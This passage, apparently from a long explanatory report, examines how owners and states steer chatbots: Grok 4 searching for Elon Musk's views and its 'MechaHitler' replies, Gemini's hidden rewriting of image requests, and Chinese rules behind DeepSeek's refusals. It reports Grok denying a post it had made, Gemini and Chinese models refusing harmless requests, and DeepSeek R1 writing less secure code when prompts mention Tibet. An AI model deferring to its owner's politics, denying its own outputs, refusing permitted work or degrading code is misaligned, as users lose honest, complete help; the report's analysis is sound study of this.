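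Willison then changed "who do you support" to "who should one support." Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison with a table of arguments for each side, although the prompt still called for a one-word answer. He also found a screenshot from another user who had asked the original question and got a different result. Grok had searched for its own earlier statements on the conflict instead of Musk's, and it answered "Palestine."

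Grok also searched for Musk's views on other subjects, but only where an opinion was at stake. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* mentions a search for his views on immigration to the United States. Grok did not search for his views when someone asked for the best type of mango.

The searches are better evidence than the prompt that Grok recited for Tufekci in May, because the software ran them and Willison could open the list of posts they returned. The comments in the summary are generated text and may misdescribe why the model did something. There is no count of how often Grok ran such searches. A handful of people published runs, and the same question can produce different searches each time.

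Willison doubted that xAI had told Grok to consult Musk. Grok readily repeated its system prompt when he asked, and the prompt contained nothing about Musk. It included an instruction to seek sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. It also contained the permission to be politically incorrect that xAI had removed from the older Grok a few days before. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when a user asked for its own because it could identify itself as Grok, xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended."

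His test with "should one" supports this guess. An instruction to follow Musk on controversial subjects should apply however the user words the question, but a model looking for its own opinion would search for Musk only when the question is about "you." The screenshot with "Palestine" also fits, because Grok's old statements are another place to look for Grok's opinion. The missing instruction is weaker evidence than it seemed on 11 July, because a day later xAI admitted that the older Grok had been reading instructions not in the published prompt.

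On 15 July, xAI gave nearly the same explanation as Willison. The company said that when the model is asked what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinion but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what xAI or Musk has said and "align itself with the company." Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line consistent with this, which users had seen in the reasoning summaries: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." xAI had an interest in calling the behaviour a mistake, and it may have drawn on Willison's post, which was already public. But nobody has produced an instruction that would contradict its account.

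xAI described a second fault at the same time. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, where it found the jokes and reports about 8 July, including the name "MechaHitler." The older Grok's worst day had become source material for the new one.

xAI fixed both problems by adding to the prompt. Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI." For questions about its own identity or preferences, a further line warned that outside sources "cannot be trusted." The new text probably changes what Grok does, but if the tendency to look to Musk came from training, the model still has it, and the prompt has to restrain it in every conversation.

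### Read's hypothesis

Max Read, a journalist who writes a technology newsletter, proposes in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that the two July stories had a common cause. He accepts that a badly worded prompt and perhaps new training data contributed to the replies of 8 July, but adds a third factor, that Grok "is trying very hard to be like Elon Musk."

Musk had encouraged people to see Grok as a version of himself. At its launch he wrote that it was "based" and loved sarcasm, and joked that he had no idea who could have guided it that way. Grok's training text surely contained many articles comparing it to Musk, so it could have learned the comparison without anyone at xAI teaching it. Read, who considers Musk an antisemite, argues that a chatbot imitating Musk would pick up the same views but not his sense of what to avoid saying in public.

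Read's best evidence, apart from the searches, is a reply Grok gave just before the worst of the episode. Asked about Musk's connection to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, Grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk, describing a short visit to Epstein's house with "my ex-wife." Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that Grok apologised for the slip, that the post disappeared almost a day later, and that Grok then denied it had ever existed. Wyatt Walls, who had found the February instruction, instead took the reply as a sign that xAI might have quietly put Grok 4 on X before the official launch, which xAI has not confirmed. If he was right, the old instructions had been written for a different model, which would help explain why they did so much harm.

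The Epstein reply could also be a copying error. Grok answers many questions using posts it retrieves, and if one of those was a statement by Musk, the model may have repeated it without changing "I" to "he."

Identification with Musk explains the searches fairly well, and xAI's account of 15 July is close to a modest version of that explanation. It explains the bot's behaviour on 8 July less well. A self-image acquired in training would be in the weights and so would affect the model wherever it was used, but xAI reported trouble only on X, and the trouble became bad enough to shut the bot down only after the update of 7 July. Musk also does not praise Hitler, as Read himself says. His hypothesis therefore works only if the old instructions turned a resemblance to Musk into a caricature, and once the explanation includes those instructions, it is hard to tell how much the resemblance adds.

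### The three explanations again

The two most likely explanations for Grok's behavior in May were an instruction from Musk and an employee acting alone, and drift was much less likely. The balance of evidence among these explanations is different for July.

An instruction from the owner explains Grok's behavior in the first few days. Musk announced the change himself, the lines added on Sunday were in keeping with what he had been demanding, and xAI never called them unauthorized. The company was also slow to give them up. Grok 4 launched with the same permission to be politically incorrect that xAI had just deleted from the older model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* shows that the prompt published after the apology still included the permission, but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims." xAI seems to have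 removed it only with the changes of 15 July, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*. It is unknown whether Musk chose the words, but the company plainly wanted Grok to be more willing to offend liberals.

It is much harder to believe that Musk wanted what happened on Tuesday. xAI was about to launch its most capable model, and coverage of the launch was full of references to Hitler. The company turned off a prominent feature of his network for more than three days and apologised at length. No evidence has emerged that he ordered those replies, and it is hard to see why he would have done so that week.

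Somebody at xAI made the update of 7 July, but this time the company did not blame a rogue employee or anyone else. It described an accident in the course of ordinary work. A saboteur could have chosen that night because it was the eve of the launch, but this is speculation.

Drift explains Grok's behavior in July better than in May. In May, Grok kept making nearly the same points under unrelated posts, which suggested a single added text. In July its replies varied with the thread, and the ones that reporters collected mostly answered posts that were already about politics or ethnicity. A chatbot absorbing its views from X should behave this way, but it should change gradually, and the change on Tuesday was sudden. xAI's account explains both the varied replies and the sudden change, because an update can make a chatbot sensitive to other people's posts overnight. Those posts then supplied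 much of the content, which nobody at the company had written.

So each explanation accounts for only part of what happened in July. xAI chose the direction, an accident made Grok far more responsive to its surroundings, and users and the model's own training led it to say things that Musk is not known to have asked for. He had wanted a chatbot less deferential to the press and had one by the weekend, but xAI could not, or at least did not, give him that change without the rest.

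If xAI's explanation is right, nobody decided that Grok should search for Musk's posts, so the searches were not owner steering. They could still move Grok's answers towards its owner's opinions, just as an instruction would. When xAI found out, it used the system prompt to tell Grok to stop.

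## Gemini's rewritten image requests

xAI was not the first company whose AI went further than its owner wanted. At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot app Gemini, formerly Bard. A user could type a request such as "a person walking a dog" and get several pictures back. About three weeks later, people on X began sharing pictures that got history badly wrong.

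The Washington Post (2024) describes a widely shared post in which a user had asked for a picture of one of America's Founding Fathers. Gemini drew four men in colonial dress: one Asian, one Black, another with dark skin, and a Native American wearing a headdress. A request for a pope produced images of an Indian woman and a Black man. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that Gemini also drew racially varied German soldiers of the Second World War.

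Some users who explicitly asked for white people did not get pictures of them. Nobody outside Google knows how often any of this happened. Shortly before Google switched the feature off, a reporter for The Washington Post asked for a beautiful woman, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, among others, and Gemini drew white people. Whatever Google had done evidently did not affect every request, and users had little reason to share the ordinary pictures.

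On Wednesday 21 February, Google said that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here." The next morning, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate any images of people.

### How software can rewrite a request

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, mostly from American and European websites, and tend to reproduce what is most common in them. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cites a finding that DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, drew white men 97% of the time for words like "CEO" or "director." OpenAI chose a cheaper fix than retraining the model on a different mix of pictures. When a user asked for a person without giving a race or gender, the software added a word such as "Black" or "female" to the request without showing the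 user.

The most detailed account of Google's version comes from the journalist Mike Solana. Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, relies on unnamed Google employees, who described roughly these steps:

1. A user types "show me an auto mechanic." Gemini recognises this as a request for a picture and passes it to a second, smaller language model.
2. The smaller model writes several new requests. One is for "an Asian auto mechanic in overalls laughing," another for an African American woman holding a wrench, and another for a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
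3. The image model checks the new requests for forbidden content, such as self-harm, and draws the pictures.
4. After a second check, this time of the pictures, the user gets a varied set of mechanics.

This works well enough for mechanics, since the user didn't specify their race. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race either, but the nationality and date make it nearly certain. The smaller model has to recognize this and leave the request unchanged. According to Solana, it was trained on examples that a third language model wrote while following several pages of Google's instructions on diversity. If few of those examples dealt with history, the smaller model had little chance to learn the exception.

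The image model has little way to detect the mistake, because it receives a request for a Black German soldier with nothing to show which words came from the user. A chatbot with a stray line in its system prompt at least receives the user's original question.

### What Google confirmed

Google confirmed its goal and that it had failed, but it did not confirm the steps above. Its fullest explanation is *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the day after the suspension. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. He added that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog," or for people in a particular historical setting, should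 get exactly that.

Raghavan named two faults. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range," which covers the Founding Fathers and the German soldiers. He also said that "over time, the model became way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. The second fault could explain why Gemini sometimes refused to draw white people, if it treated any mention of race as a warning sign, but not why users complained mainly about requests for white people. Raghavan did not say what changed "over time," though presumably somebody at Google had retrained the model or changed its instructions.

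He did not mention rewritten requests either. "Tuning" could mean fine-tuning the image model, training a second model to rewrite requests, or editing a set of instructions. Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions, so the newspaper asked Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, who offered two possibilities. Google might be adding hidden words to requests, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous." Or it might be generating, say, ten pictures, ranking them by skin tone, and showing the user the four with the darkest skin.

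Hidden words added to requests explain the pictures better than ranking does. Ranking can only choose among pictures the model has already drawn, and a model that leans towards stereotypes would hardly ever draw a Founding Father in a Native American headdress unless the request called for one. Know Your Meme reproduces a screenshot in which a user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of computer chips. Gemini declined to draw them but offered a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned." The user had mentioned none, so Google's software had probably added those words to the request.

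Gemini also described the mechanism when users pressed it. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, quotes a reply in which Gemini described adding words like "South Asian" and "non-binary" to a request for a leprechaun. This is weaker evidence, for the same reason as the instructions that Grok recited in May 2025. Still, the screenshots, the anonymous employees' accounts and OpenAI's earlier use of the technique together make it very likely that Google rewrote requests. Only Solana's sources support the details in his account, such as the number of models involved.

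Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, added little about the cause in a memo to staff on 27 February, which Albergotti (2024) published in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*. He wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and promised better testing, a better launch process and unspecified "structural changes." A few days later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco that the company had "definitely messed up," mostly by not testing thoroughly. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called the push for variety a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly."

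### The argument from the right

American conservatives saw the pictures as proof that Google had built its politics into its product. The *New York Post* put one of them on its front page. Musk, whose company xAI competed with Google, posted a cartoon that labelled xAI's path "Maximum truth-seeking" and the path of Gemini and OpenAI "Woke Racist." He also wrote that a senior Google executive had called and spent an hour assuring him that the company would fix Gemini's bias.

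Three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J. D. Vance, wrote to Google asking what decisions led to the pictures and whether the company had known about the problem before release. *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI*, from Senator Lummis' office, quotes Lee on companies using AI "to manipulate public opinion." Gemini became the standard example of the "woke AI" that a US government order targeted in 2025.

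The more careful critics argued that Google's culture had made images of Black Nazis likely, not that anyone there had asked for them. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, interviewed former employees who blamed a culture that put diversity above excellence. Solana's sources said that the Gemini team had been warned about "overdiversification" before the launch, and one said the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, suspected that the cause was fear of bad press, which he thought was no better.

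These critics could also point to Gemini's written answers. When a user asked whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, Gemini said it could not decide. Rewriting image requests can't have caused that answer, so the critics inferred that the images and the text both came from the company's politics.

Reed Albergotti, the reporter who published Pichai's memo, disagreed. As he understood it, nobody had set out to make the pope a woman or to equate Musk with Hitler, and Google had botched an attempt to reduce bias. Brin's remarks partly support him. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*, reports that Brin said Google did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it. Brin added that deep testing would turn up answers that felt "far left" in any company's model, including Grok. If he was right about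 Grok, which Musk's company makes, a leftward slant can't come only from the politics of Google's staff. The text that all these models learn from is a more likely source.

But Brin was talking about a general slant, and the soldiers came from something Google had added on purpose. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told the newsletter Platformer that the problem was solvable and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the time or resources to solve it properly. Haste explains a lot, but perhaps not everything, because a tester who asked for a handful of historical figures would probably have found the fault within minutes. Either nobody tried this or, as Solana's sources claim, people knew and the company went ahead anyway. Google's culture may explain why the fault got through even if nobody wanted it, but the evidence for this comes mostly from anonymous or disaffected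 employees speaking to publications hostile to the company's politics.

### Gemini compared with Grok

When Grok began lecturing people about South Africa in May 2025, critics on the left argued that an owner had built his politics into a chatbot, as conservatives had argued about Google 15 months earlier. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, remarked on the irony that Grok was doing what Musk had accused Google of. She saw both episodes as evidence that such systems always reflect their makers' choices, which is true, though the choices in the two cases were quite different.

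Google wanted to correct a known bias in image models and please users around the world, and it probably also wanted to avoid embarrassing headlines. It applied a general preference about who should appear in pictures. Conservatives could fairly call that preference political, and it was owner steering if a preference about representation counts as a view. Grok's instructions were narrower, like the February line that shielded Musk and Trump, or more openly partisan, like the July lines about the media and political incorrectness.

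xAI changed the text that Grok receives with a user's request, while Google very probably changed the request itself. Neither company needed to retrain its main model, and a few more tests should have caught the bad results at both.

Users could not see how Google had rewritten their requests. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said that Google designed its image generation to "reflect our global user base," but only after the complaints had started. xAI was just as secretive until it began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, and the published text did not include all the old instructions that xAI blamed for the July episode. Google has since shown that it can be more open. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a tool for developers in which a language model adds detail to requests for later versions of Google's image model. Developers can switch it off, and if the original request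 is shorter than 30 words, the tool returns the rewritten request along with the picture. In Google's example, the tool adds a tailored tuxedo and a dramatic shadow to a request for a raccoon in formal clothes.

Google wanted varied pictures of mechanics and dog walkers but almost certainly did not want varied pictures of Nazis, which brought it ridicule and a sharp fall in its share price. The July 2025 episode was similar, because the result also went far beyond what xAI had asked for. The May episode is harder to compare, because it is unknown whether Musk wanted the change. Google's executives said that the company had tuned Gemini for variety and had done it badly. Google never blamed an unauthorised change or a rogue employee.

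## Chinese censorship rules and DeepSeek

Google and xAI chose how their chatbots should behave, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public in China has less freedom. The government prohibits certain content and requires the company to register the chatbot before release. These limits became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched the best American ones at far lower cost. People all over the world tried DeepSeek's chatbot, and many found that it would not discuss the Chinese army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

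### The duty to uphold "core socialist values"

Seven government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the central legal text in July 2023. It is available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers of generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values," an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans several kinds of content. Some, such as advocacy of terrorism, would also break the rules of most American chatbots. Others are much vaguer, such as content that harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability. An accurate account of what the army did in 1989 could fall under either of these.

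Under the same article, companies must also make their chatbots' output more accurate and reliable, but the Measures give no rule for cases where accuracy harms the nation's image. In practice, the regulator seems to care more about politics than accuracy. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on audits in which CAC teams concentrated on how models answered politically sensitive questions.

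Article 9 makes the company responsible for its chatbot's output as the producer of that content. Under Article 14, a company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the fault by measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. Penalties go up to suspension of the service.

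MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services completed the national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025. The CAC also runs campaigns against services already on the market. After one in 2025, the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and others improved their blocking of political and pornographic content, according to a CAC report cited by Pan and Xu. During a similar campaign in 2026, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products, though by no means all of these cases were political, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

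Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to that public. DeepSeek could therefore have published an uncensored model for foreigners to download and offered a censored one in China, but it would have had to train and maintain both.

### How the standard tests a model

"Core socialist values" is too vague for an engineer to test. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, turns the phrase into lists and percentages. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of the standard. DeepSeek helped draft it, along with Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

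The standard lists 31 risks. Eight repeat the political and public-order bans of Article 4 nearly word for word, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover areas such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical advice. The list mentions no historical events, so the companies have to infer that it covers Tiananmen.

| What the company prepares | Minimum size | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None |
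| Sample of training data | 4,000 items checked by hand, 10% of the data checked by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| General test questions | 2,000, with at least 1,000 drawn for a test | At least 90% of answers clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with at least 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

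The 90% target is in the main text of the standard, and the refusal targets are in an appendix of reference methods. "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory, and CSET doubts that the government can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are racing to release new models. But according to its introduction, the standard is meant to support filing and registration, so a company that wants its chatbot registered has a good reason to meet the targets.

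Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on a sample of 1,000 general questions, and 930 of the answers contain none of the 31 risks, which is above the required 90%. The company then tests it on 300 questions that it should refuse. It may answer at most 15 of these, and it answers 12. The last sample is 300 ordinary questions about subjects such as Chinese geography and customs. The chatbot may refuse at most 15 of these, but it refuses 24, so it fails, because it has to meet all the targets. The engineers make it less cautious. It now refuses only 10 of the ordinary questions, but it answers 21 of the forbidden ones and fails again.

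Because the test questions are drawn at random, a model that wrongly answers exactly 5% of all forbidden questions will fail more than four in ten tests of 300 questions. With an error rate of 3%, it would pass about 98% of the time, so a careful company will aim for a rate of about 3% on both sets of questions.

The questions a model should answer also have to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs," so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that mentions China. The chatbot has to talk about Chinese history without harming the nation's image.

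A company cannot pass with a filter alone either. The 90% target applies to what the standard calls model-generated content, meaning the model's output before anything else has processed it. Suppose the model in the example gives only 850 clean answers and a perfect filter catches the other 150. No user would see a forbidden sentence, but the model would still fail, at 85%. The company therefore has to change the model itself, and if it later publishes the weights, they will include that change.

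The standard took effect more than nine months after R1's release, so it can't have directly caused R1's refusals. But the standard's drafters built on technical guidance that the same standards committee had published in February 2024, and the Interim Measures were in force throughout R1's development.

### The 2026 rules on human-like services

Since 15 July 2026, China has also had rules for AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that these rules add to the 2023 Measures without replacing them. Ordinary question-answering and work assistants are exempt, so a chatbot like DeepSeek's would be covered only if it also offered companionship.

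Much of the text is about addiction and the protection of children. For example, providers may not offer minors a virtual partner, and they must remind all users to note the time after two hours of continuous use. But the text also includes the political bans and adds that a companion must not promote "historical nihilism," the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The rules also explicitly cover training data, which must conform to socialist core values. Providers have to submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop the service.

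The same article forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, which suggests the government is worried about more than criticism. The political controls appear alongside consumer protections that many people outside China would support.

### Where DeepSeek's refusals come from

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so outsiders can run the model without the company's app and check whether a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen killings comes from the app's filter or from the model itself. If the downloaded model also refuses, either DeepSeek trained it to or it learned to from its data.

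*R1dacted* (2025) examined the downloadable version of R1 using 10,030 prompts that the model censored, and traced the censorship to both the model's weights and the online service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on the status of Taiwan, summarises this research. R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on R1's answers, which a filter in the app doesn't explain well. But the online and downloaded versions also differed in important ways, so the filter does have some effect of its own.

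DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that the company had released a month earlier and used to make R1, censored only 1,344 of the same 10,030 prompts, or 13.4%. All but 48 of these answers fell into the more common of the paper's two categories of censorship, and most of the 48 were about the Tiananmen massacre. The comparison is biased against R1, since the prompts were chosen because R1 censored them, and V3 might censor others that R1 answers. But the difference is large enough to suggest that much of R1's censorship came from training specific to R1 rather than from the text used to train both models. The Tiananmen answers suggest that the company took particular care to censor that subject in both.

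Providers can also filter models that outsiders reach through a programming interface instead of an app. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) encountered this when testing whether 19 models would help with propaganda campaigns. Chinese models refused more often than most Western ones. The researchers then tested 50 factually grounded claims critical of the Chinese government, such as that its army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Ten of the 19 models treated these much like any other political subject, with compliance falling by less than ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with harmless political ones (70%). The paper concludes that censorship, some of it by the provider and not the model, accounts for part of the apparent caution of two Chinese laboratories.

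### How much Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu made the most careful comparison between Chinese models and others. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put every question to nine models in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

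| Model | Origin | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five American models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Cultural differences in the training text might account for some of this. If they accounted for most of it, Chinese models should refuse far less often when asked in English. They refused somewhat less, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The difference between the two groups also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply weaker or more timid in general.

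ChatGLM had a low refusal rate, and the version the researchers tested was released before the Interim Measures took effect. That result would be expected if the Measures caused the refusals, but it comes from one model from one company. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish cause. They also compared several Chinese models from 2023 with DeepSeek from 2025, and they counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in short answers, which would miss a long answer that avoided the question.

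*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked many models about political figures and found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about those from other regions. But refusals are not always censorship, since the paper also counted some answers in which a model said it did not know the person. Two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, also refused at very high rates in Russian.

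Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoid much of this difficulty by comparing each model's responses to the same political request set in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional country. A model that refused political requests in general should treat all three versions alike. The Chinese models among the ten they tested were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China.

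Another experiment varied whether a request would help people act together and whether it favoured the government. The Chinese models refused more often when the request would help mobilise people, even peacefully and in support of the government. This resembles an older finding about Chinese social media, where censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets. General caution would be unlikely to produce this pattern in a model.

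But the models were cruder than those censors, because they also refused some requests for mere criticism, even though they could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company has more to fear from one forbidden answer than from several needless refusals. The standard's limit on needless refusals gives companies a reason to refuse less, but only for the kinds of question that end up in the test bank.

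### Removing the censorship, and its side effects

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't stop others from retraining the model. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1 came out, the American search company Perplexity released a version called R1 1776. Its staff had identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 to answer them factually. Perplexity reported that the new model answered questions on these subjects freely and was as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning. The company was assessing its own product, but the result is plausible, because R1 already contained a good deal of information about the subjects it wouldn't discuss. The retraining removed much of DeepSeek's censorship for a small fraction of what it costs to build such a model.

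Most people will never do this, so they use the model as DeepSeek made it. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated three DeepSeek models and reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models in the comparison. The center is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and the ratio depends on which narratives its staff chose to ask about. But academic researchers without that stake have reached similar findings.

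CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported a stranger result in November 2025. Its researchers asked R1 to write computer programs and added irrelevant details about who the programs were for. When the prompts contained no politically sensitive details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When the program was for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the time, though the programming task itself was not political. The researchers used the downloadable weights, so the app's filter was not involved.

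It is very unlikely that anyone at DeepSeek intended this. CrowdStrike guesses that training R1 to follow the official line taught it to associate words like "Tibet" with something bad, and that the association then spread to its programming, which would be a form of emergent misalignment. Nobody has confirmed the mechanism, and other details in a prompt might also make a model write worse code. If the guess is right, a Tibetan hospital could get less secure software because a regulator in Beijing wanted a chatbot not to discuss Tibetan independence.

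### What the Chinese government has obtained

In China, several competing companies built models that decline the same kinds of question. The state wrote a list of prohibitions, made registration a condition of doing business, and let the companies choose how to comply, so it did not have to write any system prompts itself. The studies can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, but the rules are by far the most likely explanation. The models refuse most on the subjects the rules cover, the regulator audits those subjects, and companies that otherwise differ in many ways behave alike on them. Shaping models this way is owner steering in the broad sense, although the wishes of DeepSeek's actual owner may have had little to do with it.

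The state's control is loose in other respects. DeepSeek's chatbot refused 36% of questions chosen for their sensitivity and responded to the rest. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around by rewording a request. The restrictions also affect people outside the Chinese government's authority, because a refusal built into the weights stays in every copy of the model unless someone removes it.

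### Whether refusing is easier than persuading

One might object that this shows very little about an owner's power to spread opinions, because a refusal is the easiest thing to teach a model. The same two sentences can answer every forbidden question. They contain no claims, so they can't contradict the model's other answers, and a tester can find them with a keyword search. To persuade people that the army acted properly in 1989, a model would have to explain away witness accounts and photographs, answer follow-up questions, and stay consistent with everything else in its training data about the period.

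The objection is right that the strongest evidence concerns refusals, where the difference between Chinese and American models is large and well measured. But Chinese models also give inaccurate answers. Pan and Xu found completely wrong answers in about 22% of DeepSeek's responses, against 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of these answers left out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model omitted the system that blocks foreign websites and explained that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law." Other answers were invented. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The censorship answer might persuade a reader who knew nothing of the subject, but the answer about Liu has no propaganda value and looks more like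 a failed attempt to avoid the topic.

Chinese chatbots may be refusing fewer sensitive questions and giving more answers that follow the state's line. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that models that describe pictures have moved from declining to discuss sensitive images to discussing them within the state's framing. The technical standard encourages this by penalising models that refuse ordinary questions about China's political system and history. Companies also may not harm the nation's image, so the remaining option is a favourable answer.

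There is also a slower way to get favourable answers, which requires no refusals. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government by training it on scripted news. They also audited commercial models and found that they described China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that these models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The tilt apparently comes from state media in the training text.

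Studies of Chinese models measure what the models write, and hardly anything is known about whether favourable answers change what users believe. But a refusal may be enough for a government's purposes. Liu and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Roberts's argument that censorship works largely by making information tedious to find. After a refusal, someone only mildly curious about 1989 will probably ask about something else, even though a determined user could reword the question or download R1 1776.

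## The view that chatbots are their owners' media

People readily compare a government that decides what chatbots may discuss to one that censors newspapers. After Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025, several American writers similarly compared chatbots' private owners to media owners. In a post that Platformer quotes, the journalist Max Read argued that the meddling might backfire on Musk because it encouraged "a political, rather than a mystical, understanding of artificial intelligence." People who treat a chatbot as an oracle may believe its answers without wondering whose opinions they are. Read thought that people who know the owner can change the answers should be as suspicious of a chatbot as of a newspaper or a cable channel, and as ready to fight over it politically.

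Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, concluded that a model ultimately expresses what its makers tell it to, whatever values it picks up from its training data. He expected later attempts to be subtler and more personal than Grok's. He also saw them as one of several ways companies turn AI against its users, along with flattery that keeps people chatting and advertisements timed for when a viewer is most absorbed. Newton had somewhat higher hopes for some of xAI's competitors, and he discloses that his boyfriend works at one of them, Anthropic.

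Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X*, written after the July episode, that no single owner, whether Musk or anyone else, should control an AI system. Every system has some bias, he argued, so what matters is who controls it, and a person with sole control will almost inevitably adjust the system to suit himself. Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda, objects when owners hide the values they put into their chatbots, though she does not ask them to keep those values out.

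None of these writers sets out the argument in exactly this way, but most of them rely on something like the following steps:

1. The owner of a chatbot can change its answers at will.
2. Users can't see that the owner has done so.
3. Many people rely on the answers, and slanted answers change what they think.
4. The owner should therefore face the scrutiny that people give a press baron, a rich proprietor whose newspapers promote his opinions.

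### How common this view was

Many commentators thought along these lines. 404 Media ran its report on the May episode under the line "Large language models are reflections of the people who program them." Parker Molloy, in The Present Age, worried about owners combining deliberate political bias with AI's growing power to persuade. The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, blamed the antisemitic replies of July on Musk's changes to Grok. Computer scientists writing in The Conversation (2025) found the episodes alarming because the techniques that keep a chatbot from saying harmful things can also be used by its owner to make it say misleading ones.

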